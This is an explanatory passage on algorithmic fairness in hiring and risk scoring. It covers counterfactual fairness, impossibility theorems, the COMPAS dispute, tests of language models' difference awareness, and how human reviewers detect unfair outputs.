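Resubmitting a file with a different entry for gender shows how the system treats a slightly different file, but not how it would have treated the applicant if she had been a man all her life. A man would not have gone to a women's college, and he might have had a longer career by now. To account for such differences, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a prediction about a person as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

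In symbols, let G be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the unrecorded background factors, and Ŷ the prediction. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x, every pair of groups g and g′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g).

The subscript G←g′ means that G is set to g′ and everything G influences changes accordingly. Both sides start from the same person's actual record, so she is compared with herself, not with a man who has the same record.

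Working this out requires a causal model, made up of a loop-free diagram of what influences what and an equation for each recorded feature. Suppose that in the graduate's line of work being a woman reduces an applicant's experience by one year, that only women attend women's colleges, and that sex has no effect on who gets a degree. The calculation then has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

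1. Abduction: infer the background factors from her record. She has four years' experience as a woman, so without the penalty she would have had five.
2. Action: set her sex to male in the model.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on sex. The record now shows five years, a degree and a different college.

Scorer A gives this record 10 + 3 = 13 and Scorer B gives it 10 + 5 = 15. Both gave her 11, so neither is counterfactually fair. Scorer A fails even though it uses only experience and a degree, which most employers would not object to.

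Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not influence, which can include background factors that the model infers. A corrected Scorer A could credit the graduate with the five years she would otherwise have had and give her 13, the same as in the counterfactual world. But a man with the same four years and degree would still get 11, and the scorer would have to know each applicant's sex.

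Kusner and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the protected attribute causes unfairness. A car insurer cannot observe aggressive driving, which leads both to accidents and to a preference for red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges them. If it uses both race and colour in a linear model, it removes the part of the preference unrelated to aggression, and the prices are counterfactually fair.

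An employer might still reply that Scorer A is entitled to count the experience a person actually has. Path-specific fairness, a variation that Kusner and colleagues mention, allows this. It permits the protected attribute to influence the prediction along some causal routes and forbids it along others. If M stands for the features on the permitted routes and m for their actual values, a simple version of the requirement is

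P(Ŷ_{G←g, M←m}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′, M←m}(U) = y | X = x, G = g).

If experience is the permitted route, the modeller changes the graduate's sex, lets her college change with it, and keeps her experience at four years. Scorer A gives 11 in both worlds and passes, while Scorer B gives 11 and 13 and fails. This works only if no forbidden route also runs through experience. If employers had hired her later because she went to a women's college, holding her experience at four years would hide that effect, and the modeller would have to separate the two influences on her experience.

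These verdicts all depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from hiring records, because nobody can observe the career the graduate would have had as a man. If the penalty for being a woman were zero years instead of one, Scorer A would be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. They add that the list of protected attributes should normally include the causes of those attributes. For example, if race is on the list, the mother's race should be too.

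*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) treats this dependence as a strength, because a causal model makes explicit the assumptions that other notions of fairness leave implicit. That is a good reason to build such models, since a critic can dispute a one-year penalty once it is written down. But a causal model helps Herbert only if someone has already built one for his applicants and can defend it, because he can't work one out from a shortlist.

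### What statistics alone cannot separate

Statistical criteria avoid these assumptions. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal selection rates among those who would succeed. Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, actual outcome and prediction, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. Their own criteria are oblivious, and they point out that no oblivious test can distinguish two situations with the same joint distribution but different causal structures.

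Take a bank and a retailer that each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, and suppose that, unusually, both later find out how every applicant would have performed. Both end up with these figures:

| Applicants | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would do well | 30 | 20 |
| Men who would not | 10 | 40 |
| Women who would do well | 18 | 32 |
| Women who would not | 6 | 44 |

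The bank's system shortlists everyone with at least five years' experience, and a smaller share of women applicants than of men have that much. At the retailer, women have as much experience as men, but the system requires five years from a man and seven from a woman. In both cases the system selects 40 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women, and among people who would do well it selects 60 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women. Any other statistic calculated from these eight numbers will also be the same for both.

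An auditor would rightly investigate both employers, but the remedies are different. The retailer should abolish its separate rule for women. The bank has to ask whether the job requires five years' experience, and why its women applicants have less of it. Equal selection rates can also be misleading, because a system that deducts points from women may still select women and men at the same rate if the women who apply are better qualified.

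This limit applies to counts of past decisions. An auditor who experiments on the retailer's system by changing the recorded sex in its files will quickly discover the double standard. But she can't learn from any experiment on the bank's system why female applicants have less experience, because the cause lies outside the system.

The outcome data may also be faulty. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts crime from arrest records, but its police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily. A system could achieve equality of opportunity with respect to arrests and still reproduce this pattern of policing.

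Researchers disagree about how far counterfactual fairness differs from the statistical criterion of equal selection rates. If a person's sex is independent of all the background factors in the model, a counterfactually fair system will also have equal selection rates. But a system with equal rates may not be counterfactually fair, since it could favour half the women and penalise the other half, giving individual women different results from those they would have had as men. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes an earlier paper's claim that the two criteria are basically the same. The independence assumption is also doubtful among job applicants, because if women expect to be turned down, those who apply may be unusually well qualified.

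### Counterfactual explanations as evidence

Applicants rarely see a causal model or the statistics. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that an explanation is valuable to the people a system judges because it is evidence that a past decision about them was fair. He distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual evidence. Positive evidence shows that changes within the person's control would have led to a better result. For example, a rejected borrower has better evidence of fairness if paying off $2,000 of debt would have got her the loan than if she would also have had to change careers. Negative evidence shows that changing something irrelevant, such as her sex, would not have helped.

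Suppose the pass mark is 12 and both scorers reject the women's college graduate with 11. One employer has marked her down for attending a women's college, but both can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with one more year of experience, and that changing the gender on her form would have made no difference. These statements give her positive and negative evidence of fairness from both employers.

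Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe the same danger in lending. A bank rejects a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. This may be true even if she would also have got it on €50,000 had she been a man. Counterfactual explanations are partial, because they are kept short enough to understand by leaving out most of the conditions for the decision. They are also local, because an explanation that is true of a retiree on a fixed income may not be true of someone on the same salary at the start of a promising career. Asher and colleagues conclude that an adequate explanation must expose biases that could harm the person who asked for it. Their loan example is invented, so it shows that a true explanation can hide a bias, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

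Leben's account can deal with the problem if somebody tests the right attributes. He requires those who produce the explanations to justify their choice of attributes. Some philosophers object that race is not a simple feature that anyone can switch without changing the rest of the person. Leben accepts this and replies that the test changes the features that best predict race, and that the result is evidence of whether race made a difference. By the same reasoning, a test for sex bias should include the women's college, and Scorer B would fail it.

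But his emphasis on control causes a problem. The graduate chose her college, so "you would have passed if you had gone to a different college" describes a change that was once within her control. It would count as evidence that Scorer B is fair, when it is really evidence of bias. Leben mentions an alternative test, whether a feature is relevant to the purpose of the decision. That works better in hiring, but somebody has to judge what is relevant, and the counterfactual explanation does not help with that.

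Leben also argues that feature attribution is unnecessary, partly because it often doesn't show how large a change would have altered the decision. That may be true for an applicant who has already received the right counterfactuals, but a reviewer who still has to find them could see from a chart showing "women's college: −2" which change to try.

### Comparing an applicant with hypothetical ones

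A program can also do the searching. The university admissions monitor from *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* is the work of Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), and it needs only the ability to submit files and read the scores. It starts from an older mathematical version of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues, under which the gap between two people's outputs may be at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the people. Biewer and colleagues replace the fixed multiple with a function f that the institution chooses. A system P treats an actual applicant i fairly if, for every possible input i′,

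d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)).

Here d_in measures how different two applicants are, d_out measures how different their scores are, and f gives the largest score gap that a given difference between applicants can justify.

For each comparison, the monitor calculates a fairness score, f(d_in) − d_out, which is negative when the gap exceeds the limit. It starts with the applicant's own file, generates an altered one, and moves to it if the score is lower. It sometimes moves to a file with a higher score to keep the search from getting stuck. When time runs out, it reports the comparison with the lowest score it has found. The monitor uses invented applicants because otherwise a person's chance of discovering unfair treatment would depend on whether someone similar enough had applied.

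Suppose an employer decides that a different college can justify a gap of at most 1 point. For the graduate, Scorer B produces a gap of 2, so the fairness score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the monitor raises an alarm if it finds that comparison. Scorer A produces no gap and gets a score of +1. But if the employer allows a gap of 3 points between colleges, Scorer B also gets +1 and the monitor raises no alarm. The employer has to decide which applicants count as similar, because the mathematics doesn't settle it. American discrimination law has a related difficulty with its test of "similarly situated" people. Leben quotes a federal appeals court that in 2019 was still asking how similar they must be.

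In Biewer and colleagues' hypothetical example, a university employee called Unica oversees the scoring of 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme, and the monitor flags three of them. One is Alexa, whose low score would mean immediate rejection. The monitor compares her with an invented applicant who has the same grades and test result and comes from the university just below hers in the official ranking, but scores far higher. Unica looks into this and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other university. Unica needed this research to understand what the monitor's comparison meant. The monitor also flags John, whose average score is too generous for someone with poor grades and 13 per cent on the test, and Unica rejects him.

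An alarm proves that the system has broken the employer's own rule about similar applicants, but the absence of one proves much less, because the search may have missed a violation. The monitor doesn't check for unfairness between groups or unfairness that arises outside the system. If discrimination deprived the graduate of a year of experience, the monitor would still accept the four years in her file. *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account of the same monitor by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, describes the inequality as a way of putting individual fairness into practice, not strictly a definition of it. The inequality measures fairness only if the institution has chosen sensible distances and a sensible f, and Biewer and colleagues call that choice an open problem. They illustrate the monitor with a toy example, and had not yet tested whether it helps people make decisions.

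### What evidence each standard calls for

By submitting altered files, a reviewer can learn some of what he would learn from reading the system's rules, and for several standards of fairness that is enough. He cannot learn this way which features have been influenced by sex or race in the world, or which of those influences are acceptable.

| Standard | Evidence it requires | Is access to the reasoning needed? |
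|---|---|---|
| Unawareness: the system does not use the protected attribute | A complete list of the system's inputs | Only to the inputs, not to their weights |
| Demographic parity: groups have equal selection rates | Group membership and results for many applicants | No |
| Equality of opportunity: people who would succeed have equal selection rates across groups | The same, plus actual outcomes, including those of rejected applicants | No |
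| Individual fairness: similar people get similar results | An agreed measure of similarity, and outputs for similar files | No, if the reviewer can submit altered files, though it shows which alterations to try |
| Counterfactual fairness: the result would be the same had the person belonged to another group | A defensible causal model, and outputs for the files it implies | No, if the reviewer can submit those files, but the causal model must come from outside the system |
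| Path-specific fairness: the protected attribute affects the result only along permitted routes | The same, plus a decision about which routes to permit | As for counterfactual fairness |
| Acceptable reasons: nothing counted against the person that should not have | The considerations behind this output, with their weights and roles, and a judgment about each | Yes |

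## Why fairness criteria conflict: the mathematics and the replies

An employer with good records can check statistical criteria of fairness, such as demographic parity and equality of opportunity, without access to a system's reasoning. But usually no system can satisfy every such criterion, because some of them contradict each other mathematically when two groups differ in how often they have the outcome that the system predicts.

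### What each criterion compares

Suppose Herbert's company uses a system that flags applicants who are likely to leave within two years, and rejects everyone it flags. A false positive is a flagged applicant who would have stayed. A false negative is an unflagged applicant who would leave early. The base rate is the share of a group that would leave early.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
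|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants whom the system flags |
| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | Among people who would stay, the share whom the system flags |
| Equal false negative rates (FNR) | Among people who would leave early, the share whom the system misses |
| Predictive parity | Among people whom the system flags, the share who would leave early, known as the positive predictive value (PPV) |
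| Calibration | Among people with any given risk score, the share who would leave early |

Because a flag costs an applicant the job, equality of opportunity here amounts to equal false positive rates.

Predictive parity resembles calibration, but a calibrated score can fail it, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a system flags everyone with a risk score above 50 per cent. If most of the women it flags have scores near 90 per cent and most of the men near 60 per cent, its flags will be right more often for women, even though a given score indicates the same risk for both sexes.

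### The identity behind the conflict

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people would leave early, and the system catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who would have stayed gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives.

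Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 50 per cent of the women but only 20 per cent of the men would leave early, perhaps because the company seldom promotes women. For both sexes, the system misses 20 per cent of early leavers and 80 per cent of its flags are right. It catches 400 of the 500 women who would leave and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who would stay, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. It catches 160 of the 200 men who would leave and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who would stay, a rate of 5 per cent. Among applicants who would have stayed, women are four times as likely as men to lose the job by mistake. The system also fails demographic parity, because it flags 500 women and 200 men.

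The company can equalise the false positive rates by flagging far fewer women or by flagging more men, but either way it gives up something else.

| | As built | Flag fewer women | Flag more men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly flagged, of 500 who would stay | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Men wrongly flagged, of 800 who would stay | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Women missed, of 500 who would leave | 100 | 400 | 100 |
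| Men missed, of 200 who would leave | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Flags that are right, women | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flags that are right, men | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Mistakes in total | 280 | 505 | 400 |

Flagging fewer women spares 75 women a wrongful rejection, but the company then hires 300 more people who leave early. Flagging more men instead helps no women and equalises the rates by wrongly rejecting another 120 men.

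Reaching demographic parity by flagging more men would be even harder. To match the 500 flags on women, the system would have to flag 500 men when only 200 would leave, so at least 300 of those flags would be wrong.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate each person's probability of having the outcome. They consider three conditions:

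- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, a score can meet all three criteria only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

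A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people who would leave early and x the average score of people who would stay. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for women and men. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so for each group

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction is undefined. Then everyone who would stay scores 0 and everyone who would leave scores 1, so the predictions are perfect.

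Neither exception helps an employer much. Nobody can predict perfectly who will resign. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. The simplest score that meets them gives every applicant the base rate, so it is useless for choosing between applicants. The theorem also covers scores that people produce, so replacing the system with a recruiter who estimates the same probabilities would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

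### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example involves COMPAS, a tool developed by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The table gives ProPublica's results for scores above 4 and the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data.

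| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders scored as higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders scored as low risk (FNR) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the tool was biased against black defendants, because among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, citing predictive parity (the second row). Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated.

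Both sides described the tool correctly. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, no imperfect tool could have met both sides' criteria exactly. But the identity doesn't show that the gap in false positive rates had to be as wide as it was. If, in each group, COMPAS had missed 38 per cent of reoffenders and been right about 61 per cent of the people it scored as higher risk, the false positive rates would have been about 41 and 25 per cent. The theorem doesn't show whether the data would have supported such a tool.

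Chouldechova calculated how such a gap could affect prison sentences. If judges gave every higher-risk defendant 12 months and everyone else none, the average sentence among people who do not reoffend would be 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, longer for black defendants than for white ones. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap. The odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

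To bring the false positive rate for black defendants down to the rate for white defendants while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) at 59 per cent, the tool would have to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

The figures themselves are open to doubt. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affects the predictive values Northpointe relied on but hardly changes the error rates ProPublica relied on. More seriously, the data record arrests rather than offences, as in the example of the city that predicts crime from arrest records. Chouldechova cites official figures showing that American police solved 46 per cent of violent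 crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Uneven policing could distort the base rates and every criterion calculated from them.

Outsiders also couldn't settle the matter by examining the tool's reasoning. ProPublica reported that Northpointe described the basics of its formula, which include education and employment, but would not disclose the calculations.

### Whether fairness requires every criterion

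The theorem is worrying only if fairness requires all the criteria, which some philosophers deny. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. It uses the best possible evidence and treats everybody alike, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet if the people are split between two rooms, the predictor can violate nearly all the statistical criteria. Hedden concludes that fairness could require only one of the criteria he considers, calibration within groups.

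For example, suppose each room holds 100 people, each with a coin. In room A, half the coins have an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and half have a 20 per cent chance. In room B, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. About 50 coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor's false positive rate is 20 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B. Its predictions of heads are right 80 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B. These differences arise because the coins in room B are harder to predict, and it is hard to see what complaint the people holding them could have against the predictor.

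Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates does not measure anything that matters for fairness. If he is right, a system does not become less fair by giving up equal false positive rates to preserve calibration.

The coin example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it is less useful as a guide to hiring, because its labels are accurate and nobody is to blame for how a coin lands. If women leave Herbert's company because it seldom promotes them, the company has helped create the risk it rejects women for. Those women could reasonably object, even though a calibrated score would measure that risk accurately.

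Deborah Hellman takes nearly the opposite view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, so it bears on what a decision-maker should believe. Fairness usually concerns what people do, so she recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. The ratio reflects how a decision procedure balances the two kinds of mistake. If it wrongly condemns two members of one group for each one it wrongly clears, but does the reverse in another group, it seems to give more weight to sparing the second group. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

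Her measure separates two cases that look similar if you compare only false positive rates. The hiring system wrongly flags 100 women and misses 100, and it wrongly flags 40 men and misses 40. The ratio of wrong flags to misses is one to one for both sexes, although the false positive rates are 20 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men. Groups with the same PPV and the same FNR always have the same ratio. COMPAS, by contrast, wrongly scored about 22 of every 100 black defendants as higher risk and missed about 14 reoffenders. Of every 100 white defendants, it wrongly scored about 14 as higher risk and missed about 19. In Hellman's view, that reversal needs an explanation, and the difference in base rates alone doesn't justify it.

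### Settling for nearly equal

Employers and public bodies rarely demand exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how much of the conflict remains if the rates only have to be close. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score that nearly meets all their conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions, but they had not shown how close it must be in practice.

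For false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, Bell and colleagues derived a formula. If the rates may differ by up to γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all combinations of the two error rates that is acceptable is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With a margin of 5 percentage points and the base rates of 50 and 20 per cent from the hiring example, the share is 0.67 − 0.11, or about 56 per cent, but this includes useless systems. For example, a coin toss has error rates and an accuracy of 50 per cent in every group, so it passes without needing the margin.

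Replacing accuracy with PPV makes the problem harder. Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the possible solutions and, with a margin of 5 points, found many when the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute in five real data sets. In 29 of the 32 combinations, a system could keep all three measures close for at least one number of people selected.

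In one of the failures, the base rates on a German exam in Ukraine were 27 per cent for rural students and 9 per cent for urban ones. But in data on travel times in New York, where base rates differed between racial groups by almost 21 points, solutions existed when anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent of people were selected. The New York base rates were closer to 50 per cent, which makes solutions easier to find. Dividing people into finer groups, such as Black women and white men instead of women and men, can widen the largest difference in base rates but never narrow it, so solutions become scarcer.

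In these experiments, the computer searched for suitable sets of people when it already knew everyone's outcome, so the 29 successes show only that such sets exist. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that would select such a set is a further step.

A small margin can also hide a large inequality. In the hiring example, suppose a better system misses 25 per cent of the women who would leave and 20 per cent of the men, and its flags are right 90 per cent of the time for women and 85 per cent for men. The false positive rates are 8.3 per cent for women and 3.5 per cent for men. No gap between the sexes exceeds 5 percentage points, but a woman who would have stayed is more than twice as likely as a man who would have stayed to lose the job by mistake.

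The problem is worse when a system selects very few people. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women are suitable for a job, and a system picks 19 suitable men and one suitable woman. With no false positives, the false positive rate is zero and the PPV is 100 per cent for both sexes. The system misses 96.2 per cent of suitable men and 99.8 per cent of suitable women, a gap of less than 4 points. The gaps on all three measures are within the margin, yet 19 of the 20 places go to men. Anyone who sets a margin should therefore look at ratios as well as differences.

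### Changing the base rates

If unequal base rates cause the conflict, another response is to ask why they are unequal. Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), argues that the conflict looks inescapable because researchers study one decision in isolation. He recommends looking at the social conditions that make the groups differ, and at how much an unfavorable decision harms people.

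At Herbert's company, the first recommendation might mean promoting women more often. If that lowered the women's base rate to 20 per cent, the system could have the same PPV and the same error rates for both sexes. The second might mean hiring flagged applicants and offering them a mentor, so that a false positive would not harm an applicant and might help her. Chouldechova makes a similar point about risk scores for offenders, some of which officials use to decide who receives support.

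This is the best answer where an institution controls the cause, as the company does here, but it isn't available everywhere. Bell and colleagues attribute differences in base rates ultimately to societal biases, which is too sweeping. In their own data from a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh, 90 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men had the condition, and biology or the way patients came to the hospital could explain at least part of that difference. Social change is also slow, and the company must decide about its applicants now. It can't use Green's argument to choose among the three columns in the hiring table.

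### When equal treatment is the mistake

Fairness criteria for language models can conflict even when error rates aren't involved, because fairness often requires treating groups alike but sometimes requires recognising a difference between them. Suppose a clothing shop bans headwear, and a manager asks a model which item the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the answer is the cap, and a model that treats the two items alike gives bad legal advice.

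Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model which ignores group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them. They wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

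They use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness asks how often the model distinguishes between groups only when it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated the same).

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between them, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

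Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on established fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

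Half of the tests concern facts. The other half concern values, and their answers are open to dispute. One value question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, and the test counts "yes" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark it differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose the tests that suit their purposes.

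Newer models have the same difficulty, but researchers disagree about why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. Across four of the value tests, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

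That supports their explanation, but there is a simpler one for some of the gains. On the affirmative action test, eight of the ten models classified group membership as relevant at the first step in more than 96 per cent of the questions, when it was relevant in only 50 per cent. A model that does this will score well on difference awareness. On two of the four tests, giving models the correct first-step decision hardly improved their final answers. Zhang and colleagues report both problems. They also limited each answer to a single token, which is a word or part of one, so the experiment shows little about how the models would do if they could reason at length.

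Employers take a risk if they give a model the same instruction for every task. "Ignore all protected characteristics" may be sensible when the model ranks applicants, but it could lead the model to give the wrong answer about the hijab.

### What a reviewer can still conclude

Fairness statistics are still useful even though no system can meet every criterion. For the hiring system, the counts show that predictive parity and equal false negative rates hold, that equal false positive rates and demographic parity fail, and that the people harmed are women who would have stayed. A reviewer can also use the counts to work out how much each remedy would sacrifice. Deck and colleagues recommend testing several measures because the results show developers where their aims conflict and may lead them to change their priorities.

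The theorem is a defence only when the company cannot improve the system in one respect without making it worse in another. If another system wrongly rejected fewer women and did no worse on anything else, the theorem would not justify keeping the one Herbert has.

In hiring, the counts are hard to get because employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have turned out. The company could run the system for two years without acting on the flags, then compare the flags with who left, but it would still learn only about the people it hired.

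Somebody then has to choose which criterion matters most, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The company might try to avoid the choice by combining the criteria into one score. For example, it could average the gaps between women and men in FPR, FNR and PPV, and prefer the system with the lowest average.

| | FPR gap | FNR gap | PPV gap | Plain average | Average if FPR counts three times |
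|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Flag fewer women | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Flag more men | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 6 |

The system as built, under which women are four times as likely to be wrongly rejected, scores best on the plain average. If false positives count for more, the best-scoring option is to flag more men, which helps no woman. The only option that spares women wrongful rejections scores best on neither average. Swapping the figures for women and men would leave every number in the table unchanged, so the average also doesn't show who is worse off. The company still made a choice when it picked the weights, and a reviewer who sees only the final score can't tell what it was.

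Averaging is even less suitable when the standards are of different kinds. A system that breaks discrimination law is unlawful however accurate it is, so the company should first rule out any option that fails the legal requirement, then weigh the drawbacks of those that remain. Wang and colleagues likewise advise against averaging their eight tests, because each concerns a different context and rests on different values. A model that knows employment law but misjudges offensive speech could have the same average as a model with the opposite strengths, and a manager with a question about a hijab needs to know which kind of model they are using.

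## Experiments with people who review AI outputs

A company that has chosen a standard of fairness still depends on reviewers to notice outputs that violate it. To find out whether they do, some experimenters ask people how fair a biased system seems. Others let people accept or overrule the system's outputs, then count who gets a loan or a job. The two methods can give different results, because people who see that a system is biased may still accept its outputs.

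### Recognising unfair outputs and being ready to flag them

A reviewer who flags most of the unfair outputs he sees may be good at recognising them, or he may just flag a lot of outputs. Langer and colleagues propose separating these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily he reports a problem, given the same evidence. (This kind of bias is a matter of caution or suspicion, not prejudice against a group.)

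The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of unfairness, which is stronger on average when the output really is unfair. Because the impressions from fair and unfair outputs overlap, he has to set a threshold and flag whatever exceeds it. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, his sensitivity d′ and his threshold c, known as the criterion, are

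d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of unfair outputs he flags, and F is the share of fair outputs he flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(70%) = 0.52 and z(85%) = 1.04. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to auditing AI recommendations, explains that a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject.

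Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, check the same outputs.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair outputs flagged (H) | 70% | 85% |
| Fair outputs flagged (F) | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.52 |
| Correct judgments if half of the outputs are unfair | 70% | 67.5% |
| Correct judgments if one output in ten is unfair | 70% | 53.5% |

Ben catches more unfair outputs than Anna, but he is no better at telling them from fair ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are unfair, he catches 85 and she catches 70, but he also flags 450 fair outputs, compared with her 270. An employer might still prefer Ben if a second look at a file takes ten minutes and a missed case of discrimination means somebody loses a job. But telling Anna to be more suspicious would only make her flag more outputs of both kinds, as Ben does. To do better than both of them, she would need better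 information or more skill in using it.

When half of the outputs are unfair, the two reviewers are almost equally accurate, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that they work in much the same way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on AI-assisted decisions for this reason. Researchers often measure people's accuracy and how often they agree with the system, but neither measure shows whether the system's design has moved people's threshold. The paper reports that when a system helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they kept about the same threshold as they had without AI.

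Nobody can calculate H or F without knowing which outputs are unfair, and that depends on the chosen standard of fairness. A single output can be unfair if the standard is that a man with April's record would have got the same rank, but not if the standard is equal selection rates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that it's hard to show that a system improperly swayed the person overseeing it when the correct outcome is unsettled. Unlike employers, experimenters can avoid this difficulty by building the bias into the system themselves.

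### What has to go right before a reviewer can object

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and they list three preconditions for doing it successfully.

- Information availability: the relevant cues must reach the reviewer in time. Herbert cannot object to the use of postal codes if he sees only three names.
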